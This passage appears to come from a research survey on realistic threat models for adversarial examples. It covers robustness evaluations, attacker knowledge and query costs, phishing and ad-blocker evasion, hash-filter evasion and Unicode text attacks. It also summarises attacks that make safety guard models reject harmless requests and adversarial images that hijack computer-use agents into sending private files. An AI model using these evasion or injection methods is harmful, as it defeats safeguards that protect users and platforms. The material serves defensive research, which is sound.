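Goodfellow noted that the figure weights all errors equally and relies on the assumption that attackers appear equally often whichever model is in use, although a weaker model may attract more of them. He also noted that the measured accuracy under attack is only an upper bound, because a better attack could lower it.

The original tests had used attacks of at most 10 steps. Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported a better attack, which ran for up to 1,000 steps on the models that Kannan and colleagues had released and cut their accuracy to 0.6%. That is no better than an undefended model, so no share of attackers would justify the defence. Engstrom and colleagues report that Kannan and colleagues accepted the result in private correspondence,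 but said their published figures came from other models, which they had not released.

*Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks* (Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2018) was somewhat more favorable. It tested newly trained versions and found that the method can add some robustness when combined with training on attacked pictures, but far less than first reported. On Tiny ImageNet, a smaller collection, the break-even point depends on the strength of the attack. The undefended model classified 53.0% of ordinary pictures correctly, and the defended one, trained half on attacked pictures, 45.2%. Under a 10-step attack they scored 3.9% and 26.3%, so the two models are equally accurate overall when about 26% of pictures are attacked. Under the strongest attack they scored 0.4% and 13.5%, which raises the break-even share to about 37%.

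The break-even point also depends on the attacker, and all these figures are for one who follows the standard rules. Against the test set attack, the defended model does worse at every value of $q$, because it makes more mistakes on ordinary pictures, whether or not an attacker sent them.

### When a fixed starting input is realistic

A simple test is whether an attacker who fails with one input could get the same benefit from another. The troll who will post any objectionable picture can try the next one, and Gilmer and colleagues advise defenders against such a person to treat every forbidden picture as a possible starting input. The person streaming a boxing match cannot switch to another match, and an advertising network that must show its clients' advertisements is in a similar position.

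Some attackers can choose an input, but only from a small set. In one of Gilmer and colleagues' examples, a face recognition system keeps a group of banned people out of an area, and they want to get any one member inside. The group can send whichever member is easiest to disguise.

An attacker with a limited number of tries may still be able to choose the starting input. Suya and colleagues' attacker ranked its whole pool of inputs before sending the target anything, and against the CIFAR-10 model the first success took 1.4 queries on average. A defender facing an attacker with a pool therefore needs to know how the model does on the inputs that are easiest to attack in a pool of that size. The average over random inputs is the right measure only when the attacker has to use the input they were given.

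## What the attacker knows and what each attempt costs

A pool of inputs helps an attacker only if they can find out which ones work. An attacker who can inspect the model can do this in private, but one who can't has to learn by trying inputs on the system itself. On many systems, a failed attempt means losing something, such as an account.

### Levels of knowledge

Gilmer and colleagues define white-box access as covering both the model and its training data. It lets an attacker compute the gradient of the loss. An attacker with black-box access learns more when the results include confidence scores, because these show whether a change helped slightly, whereas a label alone shows no difference until it flips. A stricter version of black-box access also limits the number of queries.

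In a transfer attack, the attacker needs no access to the target before submitting an input. The attacker trains or downloads a substitute model for the same task, uses full knowledge of that model to build an adversarial example, and submits the example to the target. This can work because many adversarial examples fool more than one model, but it succeeds less reliably than an attack fitted to the target.

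Fenaux and Kerschbaum drew on 83 recent papers about image classifiers to build a finer scheme. They divide the attacker's knowledge into four categories: the model, the data, the training procedure and any added defence. Within each category, one piece of knowledge dominates another if an attacker who has the first can efficiently compute the second. With $O_M$ for access to the model's parameters, $O_S$ for access to its scores and $O_L$ for access to its labels, the order is

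$$O_L \sqsubset O_S \sqsubset O_M.$$

An attacker who has the parameters can run the model to get the scores, and one who has the scores can pick the highest to get the label. Other pairs can't be ranked this way. For example, an attacker who knows only the network's architecture can't compute the scores, and one who sees only the scores can't directly tell the architecture. For data, the scheme distinguishes the training set, other data from the same source, and unrelated data. An attacker may have any combination of these, including none, so this category has eight possibilities.

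Fenaux and Kerschbaum also compared published success rates against undefended ImageNet models. An attack that used only labels succeeded 99.5% of the time, one that used scores 98.5%, and white-box attacks between 95.6% and 100%. Three transfer attacks averaged 72%, 80% and 93%, while a fourth reached only 19% on a single model. Small differences between these figures mean little because the papers used different norms and limits. For example, the labels-only attack beat one of the white-box attacks, even though anyone with the parameters can work out the labels too. The success rates also don't measure how many queries each attack needed.

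### Hardness inversion

Comparing attackers who know different amounts is a simple way to check whether a defence was tested properly. If two attackers have the same goal and input constraint, but one knows everything the other knows and more, the model's true accuracy against the better-informed attacker can't be higher, because that attacker can ignore the extra knowledge and copy the other. If a paper reports 60% accuracy under white-box attack and 40% under black-box attack, the white-box figure is too high by at least 20 percentage points. This is the most telling form of hardness inversion, because white-box tests are supposed to be harder.

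Hardness inversion usually happens because the attacker's search gets stuck. Some defences make gradients useless to the attacker without removing the adversarial examples, so a gradient-based attack fails while a cruder one succeeds. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) describes three forms of this problem and ways to get around each. Its attacks circumvented seven of nine defences that a leading machine learning conference had accepted that year. The absence of hardness inversion doesn't show that an evaluation is sound, because both of the attacks it compared may have been weak.

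What the attacker knows also depends on who moves first. In white-box tests, the defender commits to a model and the attacker then studies it. If the attacker has to commit to a method first, that method produces a recognisable kind of input, which the defender can collect and train on. Gilmer and colleagues point out that many papers on detecting attacks never specified the order. A detector that fails against an attacker who has studied it may still be useful against attacks that predate it.

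### The price of a detected attempt

Researchers usually measure a black-box attack by its total number of queries. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, argue that this is the wrong measure for systems that look for bad content. A social media site doesn't mind if somebody uploads a thousand holiday photographs, but it may suspend an account after a few uploads that its filter flags as pornographic. They propose this cost instead:

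$$\text{cost} = Q_{\text{total}}\, c_0 + Q_{\text{flagged}}\, c_{\text{flagged}}.$$

Here $c_0$ is the small cost of any query and $c_{\text{flagged}}$ is the extra cost of one that the filter flags. They estimate from the published rules of Facebook and Twitter that a flagged query costs 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as an ordinary one. Existing attacks did badly by this measure because between 50% and 84% of their queries were flagged in the six cases tested.

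Many of the flags come from one repeated step, searching between a harmless picture and a forbidden one for the point where the filter's decision changes. Halving the interval each time is fastest. With 1,000 possible positions, it takes about ten queries, but about half of them land on the forbidden side and are flagged. Moving in small steps from the harmless side takes up to 1,000 queries, but only the last one is flagged. The title refers to a puzzle with the same structure, about finding the highest floor from which an egg survives a fall.

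Debenedetti and colleagues redesigned attacks along these lines and cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. They also tried one of the redesigned attacks on a commercial detector of sexual images, using 200 pictures. The original attack needed 225 queries for a typical picture, 172 of them flagged, and the new one needed 311, with 79 flagged. By the formula, the new attack costs less if a flag adds more than about $0.92\,c_0$, which any penalty would. The redesigned versions of some attacks limited by the $\ell_2$ norm needed 350 to 1,420 times as many queries in total, which is worthwhile only if flags are extremely expensive.

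Even 79 flags is a lot, because Facebook restricted accounts for a day after seven violations. Under that rule, the attacker would need about 12 accounts to get one picture through, compared with 25 for the original attack. The commercial detector imposed no such penalty, and nobody has tested the attack against a platform that was trying to ban the attacker. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) objects that a few hundred flagged queries are more than enough to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) reports improvements of up to 40% in some settings with a more general method. If the full 40% applied to the 79 flags, about 47 would remain, and the attacker would need about seven accounts.

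An attacker who can choose the picture may find it easier to upload unaltered ones until one gets through. If a filter misses 5% of forbidden pictures, a troll who does this will draw 19 flags on average before the first success, enough to use up about three accounts. Transfer attacks draw no flags until the real attempt, provided the attacker already has a good substitute model. Training a substitute on the target's own answers means sending the target forbidden pictures to label, which draws flags again.

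### How real attackers have behaved

In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) looked for evidence of what attackers do outside the laboratory. They found no case involving adversarial examples or gradients in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI. They then asked a security company for data from its deep learning phishing detector. In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages, which experts had to sort by hand.

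Most of these pages were unlike anything in the training data. Apruzzese and colleagues looked more closely at a small subset of the rest and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. The tricks were old and needed no knowledge of the model. According to PromptRiskDB, an online catalogue of attacks on AI systems, 25 pages changed the style of the company's name, 23 blurred the logo and 20 cropped it. Each other trick appeared on fewer pages. The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one trick.

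Later papers describe the 9,000 pages as "evasions" or false negatives, which makes the attackers sound more successful than they were. *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) explains how a commercial detector of this type works. The detector compares each page with the sites of known brands. It marks the page as phishing if its confidence in a match is high, treats it as harmless if its confidence is low, and sends anything in between to a queue for people to check. A page in that queue has escaped automatic blocking but has not evaded the whole system, and according to PromptRiskDB, other components identified the pages.

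A phishing page also has to fool its victim. Draganovic and colleagues showed evasive pages to 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing, and found that some pages deceived most participants while others deceived few. Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024), in *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, ran two studies with 470 people who knew that the topic was phishing. Participants found real evasive pages, drawn from the same set of 100, easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. Pages that get past the detector may therefore fool fewer victims, which query counts don't measure.

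Query counts also leave out the attacker's time. Apruzzese and colleagues examined a 2021 contest in which teams had to get phishing pages past black-box detectors with as few queries as possible. The winning team used 320 queries but was the last to submit a solution, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing. An attacker who cares more about saving time than queries might well prefer the third-place team's approach.

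Some systems give attackers very little to learn from. Facebook's spam defence, the third case study, has several layers, each combining machine learning with other methods. The early layers block attacks at scale, including attempts to probe the system with many queries. Few events reach the last layer, where deep learning is most useful. The final decision draws on several layers and arrives after a delay, so an attacker can't easily tell which change affected the outcome.

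The title of the paper is stronger than its evidence. In their conference talk, Apruzzese and colleagues asked whether real attackers compute gradients and answered, "We cannot prove it (yet)". An input rarely shows how the attacker found it, and a successful attack may never reach an incident database. More recent work hasn't settled the question. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), on network intrusion detectors, repeats that there is no concrete evidence of such attacks, but its source is Apruzzese and colleagues. *Evaluating the Robustness of a Production Malware Detection System* (2025) acknowledges that real adversaries may use trial and error, and assumes that they would otherwise follow much the same strategy as its gradient-based attack. *A closer look at modern evasive phishing emails* (Boulila, Dacier and colleagues, 2025) covers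 ten months of phishing messages that had passed every security layer at five companies, but includes only those that a recipient noticed and reported.

### What access outsiders have

Between April and July 2023, Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 271 people who worked with AI in industry about what outsiders could see or submit (*Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, 2024). Only 4.1% described a system open to white-box attack, where outsiders had both the model and a way to submit inputs. The share was 34.6% for black-box attack, and 48.1% said outsiders could not query the model at all.

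Grosse and colleagues then compared the number of queries that systems allow with the number that published attacks need. In this breakdown, the share of systems allowing no queries is lower, at 36.5%.

| Number of queries | Systems that allow it | Published black-box attacks that need it |
|---|---|---|
| None | 36.5% | – |
| Fewer than 100 | 15.5% | 2 |
| 100 to 1,000 | 4.8% | 8 |
| 1,000 to 100,000 | 7.4% | 1 |
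| More than 100,000 | 1.1% | 0 |
| Unlimited | 15.6% | – |
| No answer | 19.1% | – |

They conclude that researchers concentrate on a range of query budgets that is rare in practice. Few systems fall in that range, but an attack that needs 1,000 queries also works on any system that allows more. Counting those systems brings the share to about 24%, so these attacks are more relevant to practice than the table suggests. The survey also relies on practitioners' descriptions of their own systems, and it left out people who worked only with products like ChatGPT, which anyone can query.

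Defenders have to judge how far to rely on an attacker's ignorance. Apruzzese and colleagues see value in defences that work only against poorly informed attackers, because those attackers are more common. Gilmer and colleagues quote older advice that designers of a secure system should assume as little as possible about what they can keep secret, but that assuming an all-knowing attacker makes a test too pessimistic.

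### Knowledge and input constraints together

The table below gives one example of each input class, mostly from Gilmer and colleagues. The last two columns are rough judgments about a typical case.

| Input class | Example | Likely knowledge | Cost of a detected attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable perturbation | Laboratory test, with no convincing real case | White-box, by assumption | None |
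| Content-preserving perturbation | Pirate streaming a boxing match | Black-box: whether the stream stays up | The stream, perhaps the account |
| Non-suspicious input | Banned person in disguise | Little or none | Guards stop the intruder |
| Content-constrained input | Spammer | Black-box: whether test messages arrive | A blocked account or address |
| Unconstrained input | Thief with a stolen phone | Black-box, with the device in hand | One fewer try before the phone locks |

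Attackers who know little about a system often work under loose input constraints, because a tight constraint leaves few usable inputs and finding one takes precise information. With a loose constraint, guessing may be enough. Gilmer and colleagues fooled a well-defended digit classifier in a median of six queries by drawing lines across the digits. Debenedetti and colleagues' best attack within the $8/255$ limit was flagged 103 to 181 times per picture, although on different models and harder images.

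An attacker can have both detailed knowledge of the model and freedom over the input, or can have neither. In Grosse and colleagues' survey, 7.7% of practitioners said their model was publicly available, and an attacker who can study such a model may also be free to submit anything. An attacker is worst off when they must get one particular banned picture past a filter they know nothing about, on a site that closes the account at the first failure.

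## When a change must be invisible to people

Gilmer and colleagues did not find a convincing case of an attacker who must make invisible changes. Researchers have since proposed several candidates, including advertisements altered to get past ad blockers and pictures used to take over AI agents. To judge these candidates, we need to know, among other things, which changes people can see, and the norms in the standard rules are a poor guide to that.

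### Where norms and eyesight disagree

Take a greyscale picture of 100 by 100 pixels whose columns alternate between black (0) and white (1), and shift the pattern sideways by one pixel. Every black column turns white and every white column turns black. The result still looks like the same fine stripes, but all 10,000 values have changed by the maximum:

$$\|\delta\|_0 = 10{,}000, \qquad \|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{10{,}000} = 100, \qquad \|\delta\|_\infty = 1.$$

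No change to this picture can be larger in any of the three norms. Painting it a uniform mid-grey would erase the stripes but move each value by only 0.5, for an $\ell_2$ distance of 50.

*Wasserstein Adversarial Examples via Projected Sinkhorn Iterations* (Wong, Schmidt and Kolter, 2019) makes the same point with a six-pixel picture. It proposes measuring changes by the Wasserstein distance, which is roughly the amount of brightness moved multiplied by how far it moves. A one-pixel shift is small by this measure. An attack limited to the equivalent of moving 10% of a picture's brightness by one pixel cut an ordinary CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 94.7% to 3%.

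Few photographs are as extreme as the stripes, but Gilmer and colleagues point out that a one-pixel shift is a large change in any $\ell_p$ norm for most images. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, found that such a shift significantly changed leading models' internal representations of about 40% of test images. Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, allowed rotations of up to 30 degrees and shifts of up to about a tenth of the picture's width. The worst combination for each picture cut accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 93% to 3%. A 30-degree tilt is obvious next to the original, but someone who sees only the tilted photograph may assume the camera was tilted.

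Norms also give the same size to changes that look very different. In a demonstration that Gilmer and colleagues reprinted, Wang and Bovik (2009), in *Mean Squared Error*, altered a photograph of Einstein in several ways and measured the average squared change per pixel (MSE). For a picture with $n$ pixels, this determines the $\ell_2$ distance:

$$\|\delta\|_2 = \sqrt{n \cdot \text{MSE}}.$$

Six of the altered copies have an MSE between 306 and 313, so they are almost equally far from the original. The slightly brightened copy looks nearly the same as the original, but the blurred and heavily compressed copies are plainly damaged. A copy shifted slightly sideways loses almost no visible quality, yet its MSE is about 872, making it 1.7 times as far from the original in $L_2$ distance. Raising the distance limit $\epsilon$ therefore doesn't help, because any limit high enough to allow the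 shifted copy also allows the damaged ones.

Their other examples apply to every $\ell_p$ norm. Brightening all the pixels by about 20 of the 255 steps produces a slightly paler picture. Brightening some pixels and darkening others at random, by the same amount, covers the picture in noise. Both changes have the same size under any $\ell_p$ norm, because the norm doesn't depend on the signs of the changes.

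Sen, Zhu and colleagues (2019), in *Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?*, tested whether some less common value of $p$ might match human vision. Participants strengthened a change to a photograph step by step until they could just see it. Excluding those who failed attention checks left 42 of the 68 participants. In one comparison, the change affected 288 colour values in a photograph of a cat. The typical participant noticed it at a strength of 62 steps when these values were scattered at random, and at 37 steps when they were around the cat's eyes. At equal strength the two changes have the same size in every $\ell_p$ norm, so no choice of $p$ can explain the difference.

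Sen and colleagues also surveyed 32 papers and found that 27 used pixel norms in their attacks. Half of them used these norms because other papers had, and a fifth of them assumed without evidence that the norms match human perception.

A norm bound can also be too loose. *On the Suitability of Lp-Norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* reports user studies in which people compared small photographs and handwritten digits with versions altered within commonly used limits. Participants frequently took the two versions for different objects or digits. A sufficiently tight bound guarantees that nobody can see the change, but it excludes many other changes that nobody can see. An attacker whose changes had to be invisible would therefore have more options than the standard test covers.

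### Three conditions for a binding constraint

Whatever measure of visibility a defender uses, somebody still has to be looking. Gilmer and colleagues' objections to the usual examples suggest that an attacker is really bound to invisible changes only if three conditions hold:

- Someone other than the attacker fixes the starting input, so the attacker can't swap it for an easier one.
- A person who would object to the change sees the result.
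- The attacker has no easier way to reach the same goal.

The constraint is looser if the person who sees the result doesn't have the original, because the result then only has to look ordinary. Sen and colleagues let participants look back at the original at any time, but acknowledge that a real inspector may not have it. Gilmer and colleagues add that detection depends on how much time observers have and whether they are motivated to look for differences. People might miss a change in a busy feed but notice it if they inspected it for a minute.

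Check fraud does not require an invisible change. Papernot and colleagues suggested that an attacker could alter a check so that a bank's neural network would read a larger amount than the one written. But fraudsters can choose which check to present, so they don't have to start from a particular one. If a teller later looks at the image, an invisible change works against the fraudster, because the teller sees a check for $100 beside a payment of $1,000 and the bank reverses the transaction. Gilmer and colleagues note that check fraud already exists without any attack on machine learning, and that traditional forgery may be more attractive because the image would match the payment. Licence plates altered to confuse traffic cameras have a similar weakness, since a person may review the photograph.

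### Perceptual ad blocking

Web advertising is a much stronger candidate. In *AdVersarial*, Tramèr, Dupré and colleagues (2018) respond to Gilmer and colleagues and call ad blocking "a perfect example where this threat model is entirely appropriate".

Online advertising involves users, publishers who run websites, advertisers, and ad networks that place advertisements on publishers' pages. When a user installs an ad blocker, the blocker's developer is the defender. Publishers and ad networks lose money when the blocker works, so they have a reason to attack it. Most ad blockers rely on shared lists of the web addresses and page code that advertisements use, and websites respond by changing the code. Facebook repeatedly rewrote the code behind the word "Sponsored" on its advertisements, but users still saw the same word.

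Perceptual ad blockers try to end this contest by recognising advertisements from their appearance. Some still use page code to find the images they examine, which leaves them vulnerable to the same tricks as earlier ad blockers. Others examine the page as the browser displays it. In both cases the classifier runs on the user's computer, so an attacker can download it, study it in full and take time to prepare an attack, while the ad blocker has to decide almost immediately.

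Tramèr and colleagues attacked seven visual classifiers taken from or modelled on existing tools. Several look for AdChoices, a small logo that the advertising industry uses to mark advertisements. Others look for the advertisement itself, either in a frame (a part of the page that can show content from another site) or in a screenshot of the whole page.

| Classifier | Target | Missed without an attack | Change used in the attack | Evasion rate |
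|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hashing, which compares coarse patterns of light and dark | AdChoices logo | 3 of 41 | Up to 3 transparent rows or columns | 100% |
| SIFT, which matches distinctive points such as corners | AdChoices logo with text | 0 of 17 | $\ell_2 \le 1.5$ | 100% |
| Text recognition | The word "AdChoices" | 1 of 17 | $\ell_2 \le 2.0$ | 100% |
| Object detector | AdChoices logo in a frame | 5 of 29 | $\ell_\infty \le 4/255$ | 100% |
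| Neural network from earlier research on advertisements | Advertisement in a frame | 21 of 39 | $\ell_\infty \le 2/255$ | 100% |
| Percival, built into a browser | Large advertisement in a frame | 3 of 33 | $\ell_\infty \le 2/255$ | 100% |
| Object detector | Advertisements in a page screenshot | 6 of 30 | Nearly transparent layer that the publisher puts over the page | 100% |

For the last classifier they also tested an ad network that can alter only its own advertisements, within $\ell_\infty \le 4/255$. The paper gives this attack's success rate as 95% in one place and 100% in another. The samples were small (the screenshots covered 30 advertisements on ten news sites), but the attacks worked on very different kinds of classifier.

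The first row also illustrates the problem with norms. Average hashing ignores small norm-bounded changes by design, so a test under the standard rules would have made it look secure. Adding a few rows of transparent pixels moves the logo within its image file, which can be a large change in any norm, but the displayed advertisement looks the same.

There is a good case for assuming a fixed starting input. An ad network has to show the campaign its client has paid for, so it can't keep trying new advertisements until one gets past the classifier. Advertisers have more freedom because they design the campaign. They could test twenty layouts on a downloaded copy of the classifier without anyone knowing. They might not need many attempts against one of the seven classifiers, which missed more than half of the unaltered advertisements.

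With ad blockers, it is harder to say who would object to a visible change. Users install an ad blocker because they object to advertisements, so an advertisement that gets through annoys them whether or not they can tell that someone altered it. They have never seen the original, so a slightly different background would mean nothing to them. The advertiser has the original and might dislike seeing a logo distorted, but also wants people to see the advertisement and could agree to a redesign. Tramèr and colleagues assume that publishers and ad networks want to avoid spoiling the page for users, which is a reason to limit the changes but doesn't require the altered page to be indistinguishable from the original.

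Whether the publisher has an easier option depends on the ad blocker. If it relies on page code, the publisher can rewrite the code, as Facebook did. This doesn't work against an ad blocker that examines only the displayed page, but the publisher could still detect the ad blocker and ask the user to turn it off. About 30% of the 10,000 most popular websites already used scripts to detect ad blockers. Radio stations have fewer alternatives, because their advertisements arrive in the same audio stream as the programme and there is no page code to rewrite. Tramèr and colleagues added nearly inaudible noise to the advertisements in a demonstration podcast, and all the advertisements got past AdblockRadio, a program that recognises advertisements by their sound.

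Ad blocking therefore fits the standard rules about the starting input and the attacker's knowledge well, but the constraint on appearance seems looser than Tramèr and colleagues suggest. The attacker must keep the advertisement's content and make a page that looks normal, and invisible changes are one convenient way to do both.

### Pictures that trip safety filters

The attacker in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* publishes harmless pictures that make an AI service's safety filter reject requests from anyone who uses them. The paper tested this attack on four guard models, which screen requests before another model answers. With an $\ell_\infty$ limit of $16/255$, the guard models rejected between 75.6% and 85.9% of the harmless pictures on one dataset when the pictures were paired with realistic requests that the attacker had not seen. At $8/255$, the attack succeeded 78.4% of the time against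 one of the four, Meta's Llama Guard 3 Vision. Compressing the pictures reduced this rate to 71.2%, and smoothing them reduced it to 61.4%.

An attacker needs full access to the service's guard model to reach these rates. Pictures made for one guard model fooled another only 0.7% to 3.7% of the time. *The Boy Who Cried Wolf* presents this as an advantage for an attacker who runs a competing service, since the pictures would not disrupt the attacker's own filter. The low rate also means a service can avoid most of the harm by using a guard model the attacker doesn't have.

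To show that the changes are invisible, the paper relies on the norm limit, sample pictures and LPIPS, a score that uses a neural network to estimate how different two images look. Its altered pictures scored 0.21 at the tighter limit and 0.31 at the looser one. *Perceptual Adversarial Robustness* found that one version of LPIPS correlated strongly (0.94) with how easily people detected adversarial changes. Higher scores therefore tend to mean more visible changes, but the correlation doesn't show that people would miss a change with a score of 0.31.

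The changes don't need to be invisible here, because the attacker chooses the pictures. The attacker might even find unaltered pictures that the filter wrongly rejects. We can't tell from the experiment how hard that would be, because the researchers kept only pictures that Llama Guard classified as safe and replaced any request that triggered a false alarm on an unaltered picture.

### Pictures that take over agents

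An AI agent that operates a computer often sees the screen through screenshots, so any picture on the screen can affect what it does. *MIP against Agent* (Aichberger, Paren and colleagues, 2025) describes an attacker who posts a slightly altered image on social media or offers it as desktop wallpaper. If an agent working on a user's harmless task takes a screenshot that includes the image, the model outputs commands the attacker chose, such as ones that send the attacker private files.

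This attacker controls much less of the input than one who alters an entire picture. If $R$ is the part of the screen that shows the attacker's image, the permitted changes are

$$\{\delta : \|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon \ \text{ and } \ \delta_i = 0 \text{ for every } i \text{ outside } R\}.$$

The change also has to work after the agent resizes the screenshot, and on tasks and screen layouts that the attacker didn't anticipate. Aichberger and colleagues report that their images worked on unseen tasks and layouts, and against several agents.

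These conditions are demanding, but they come from the agent's software and the limited space on the screen. The attacker can still choose any image. Other users see the post without an original to compare it with, so strange but plausible abstract art could work just as well. If the agent works unattended, there may be nobody watching.

Attackers also have easier ways to mislead agents, such as the pop-up windows and plainly written instructions used in earlier work that Aichberger and colleagues cite. They argue that filters are getting better at catching malicious text, which is a good reason to put the attack in an image. But a text filter would also miss an image with an obvious pattern, so avoiding the filter is no reason to make the change invisible to people. Invisibility helps mainly if the attacker wants people to share the image widely or leave it on their screens for months.

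Two later papers also give the attacker control of an image. In *AgentHijack* (2026), the attacker controls one visible region of a web page, and an attack succeeds only if it changes the computer's final state, for instance by modifying a settings file. *Adversarial Images Hijack Web Agents from Visual Grounding to Browser Execution* (2026) requires the attacker to finish the image before the page appears, without knowing exactly where on the page it will be. The main tests in both papers assume the attacker can prepare the image using the same model the agent runs on. The second paper describes its work as a search for worst-case weaknesses, which is a more modest claim than predicting what attackers will do.

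### Artists who alter their own pictures

Some people who alter images to mislead a model are protecting their own work. Artists can use Glaze and Nightshade, two tools from the University of Chicago, to alter digital artworks before publishing them. Glaze is meant to stop an image generator trained on an artist's pictures from copying the artist's style. Nightshade is meant to teach the generator false associations, so that a request for a dog might eventually produce a cat. Both tools act on training data, so the altered pictures are not adversarial examples in Gilmer and colleagues' sense, but the artists similarly want changes that people won't notice.

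Artists who use Glaze meet the three conditions better than most attackers do. An artist who wants to protect a particular painting can't substitute another one. The artist has the original and would object if the published copy looked worse. Keeping the painting offline would protect it, but the artist wants to publish it. How visible the changes may be is still a matter of taste, and Glaze lets artists accept more visible changes in return for stronger protection.

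Once an artist puts a protected picture online, anyone can copy it and spend years looking for a way to undo the protection, and the artist can't update the copies. The invisible change therefore has to withstand removal methods that don't exist yet, which is a harder requirement than any in the standard rules. *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (Hönig, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that simple methods, such as enlarging the image with standard software, greatly weakened existing protections, including Glaze. *LightShed* (Foerster, Behrouzi and colleagues, 2025) trained a model to recognise the protective changes and subtract them. The model detected pictures protected by Nightshade with 99.98% accuracy.

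### Text that looks the same but isn't

A change to text can be invisible in a stricter sense, because computers store characters as numeric codes and different sequences of codes can produce the same words on the screen. Some characters have no visible form, some letters from different alphabets look alike, and some codes change the order in which characters appear. In *Bad Characters*, Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021) used these differences to attack language systems. A single hidden change significantly reduced the performance of vulnerable models, and three broke most of them. The attacks also worked on commercial systems from Google and Microsoft.

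In many of these cases the two versions of the text display identically, pixel for pixel, so even a careful reader comparing them would see no difference. No norm limit on changes to a photograph gives such a clear guarantee. Most attackers don't need that guarantee, though. Someone who wants to get an insult past a filter can misspell it, because the person it is aimed at will still understand, and can reword it if that fails.

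A more convincing case would involve a document that the attacker isn't allowed to change. Suppose a court orders a company to hand over its emails, and the company wants the other side's search software to miss one of them. The company can't substitute a different email, and the opposing lawyers would object if they saw signs of tampering. Hidden codes in the text could make the software miss a name that is legible on the screen. Even then, the company might find it easier to hide the email among a million others. The defence is also much simpler than for photographs, because the software can convert the text to a standard form before searching it, or read the words from an image of the page, as a person would.

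## When the content must survive: pirated streams and banned images

Most people who upload banned pictures or videos don't need their changes to go unnoticed, unlike a company that hides an email from a court. If the uploader has to get one particular work past the filter, rather than just any banned picture, the attack is a content-preserving perturbation.

### Pirates and abusers

In Gilmer and colleagues' example of a pirated pay-per-view boxing match, an automated system compares streams with the official broadcast and may shut down any that match. Pirates already evade such systems without using machine learning. They crop the video, film a television screen, or hide films inside 360-degree videos.

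Someone who posts intimate pictures to harass the person in them faces the same constraint as the pirate, but some people who come across the pictures will report them, and the victim may too. Gilmer and colleagues suggest that such reports could let a platform use a fairly weak classifier. A platform can't rely on reports to stop the pirated boxing match, because its viewers want the stream to stay up and are unlikely to report it. The pirate also needs the stream to survive only until the fight ends, whereas a picture can do harm for as long as it is online.

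### How matching works

A filter for known works checks whether a picture matches one in a library of banned or protected works, without needing to understand what the picture shows. An exact comparison of files would fail if someone resized the picture, so these systems compare perceptual hashes, which are short codes that change gradually as a picture changes. *Adversarial Detection Avoidance Attacks* (Jain, Creţu and de Montjoye, 2021) describes several. One of the simplest, average hashing, shrinks the picture to 8 by 8 grey squares, then writes 1 for each square brighter than the average and 0 for the others. A photograph and a compressed copy of it usually get nearly the same 64 bits.

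Let $h(x)$ be the hash of an uploaded picture $x$, let $x_1, \dots, x_N$ be the pictures in the library, and let $d$ be the distance between two hashes, such as the number of bits that differ. The system flags the upload if

$$\min_i\, d\big(h(x), h(x_i)\big) \le T.$$

With a threshold $T$ of 3, the system flags any picture whose hash differs from a banned picture's hash in at most three bits. Let $P(x_0)$ be the set of pictures that keep the content of a banned picture $x_0$. An uploader who starts with $x_0$ needs a picture $x$ in $P(x_0)$ whose hash differs from every hash in the library in more than $T$ bits. Raising $T$ makes this harder, but the system then flags more innocent pictures.

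### Music filters

Copyright filters for music also compare short codes, usually called fingerprints. Saadatpanah, Shafahi and Goldstein (2019), in *Adversarial Attacks on Copyright Detection Systems*, argue that copyright filters in general are especially vulnerable to attack. The uploader sends a file straight to the server, so the changes don't have to survive a camera or microphone. Nearly all uploads are legitimate, so the filter needs strong evidence of a match before it blocks anything. Many legitimate works also closely resemble protected ones.

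They tested AudioTag, a free music recognition service, and YouTube's Content ID. The workings of both systems are secret, so they first built a small neural network based on the published method behind Shazam, an app that identifies songs. The method measures how strong each frequency is over time, keeps only the peaks, and matches recordings by the positions of those peaks. They altered 30-second clips of two hit songs to fool this network, then submitted the clips to the real systems.

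Both systems recognised the original clips and missed the altered ones. On a scale where audio values run from 0 to 1, fooling AudioTag took changes of up to 0.03, which listeners would not easily notice. Content ID took changes of up to 0.10, which were quite noticeable but left the songs immediately recognisable. The attack would therefore suit a pirate, but not someone who needed to hide the tampering. Random noise also got past both systems, at 0.12 for AudioTag and 0.32 for Content ID, so a pirate with no technical knowledge might succeed if the audience would put up with the noise. The test used only two songs, and the results describe Content ID as it was in 2019.

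### Image hashes

Jain and colleagues ran a much larger test on five image hashes, including PDQ, which Facebook uses. They were evaluating client-side scanning, a proposal to check pictures on a user's phone because encrypted messaging stops the company from checking them in transit. They assumed that attackers can hash as many pictures as they like on their phone but don't know how the algorithm works. The attack estimates which small changes move the picture's hash away from the original hash, and continues until the distance between the two exceeds the threshold for a match.

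In ten runs of 1,000 pictures each, the attack succeeded on every picture for four of the hashes and failed on one picture for average hashing. Jain and colleagues kept the changes small, and most were hard to see. An uploader who only has to preserve the content could make much larger changes.

Higher thresholds did not stop the attack and caused an enormous number of false alarms. The table gives rough estimates for WhatsApp, assuming people share 4.5 billion pictures a day and the library holds 100,000 banned ones.

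| Hash | Wrongly flagged per day, lowest threshold | Middle threshold | Highest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| PDQ | 1 million | 130 million | 1.6 billion |
| pHash | 2 million | 104 million | 3.3 billion |
| dHash | 3 million | 106 million | 796 million |
| pHash without rounding to bits | 18 million | 179 million | 660 million |
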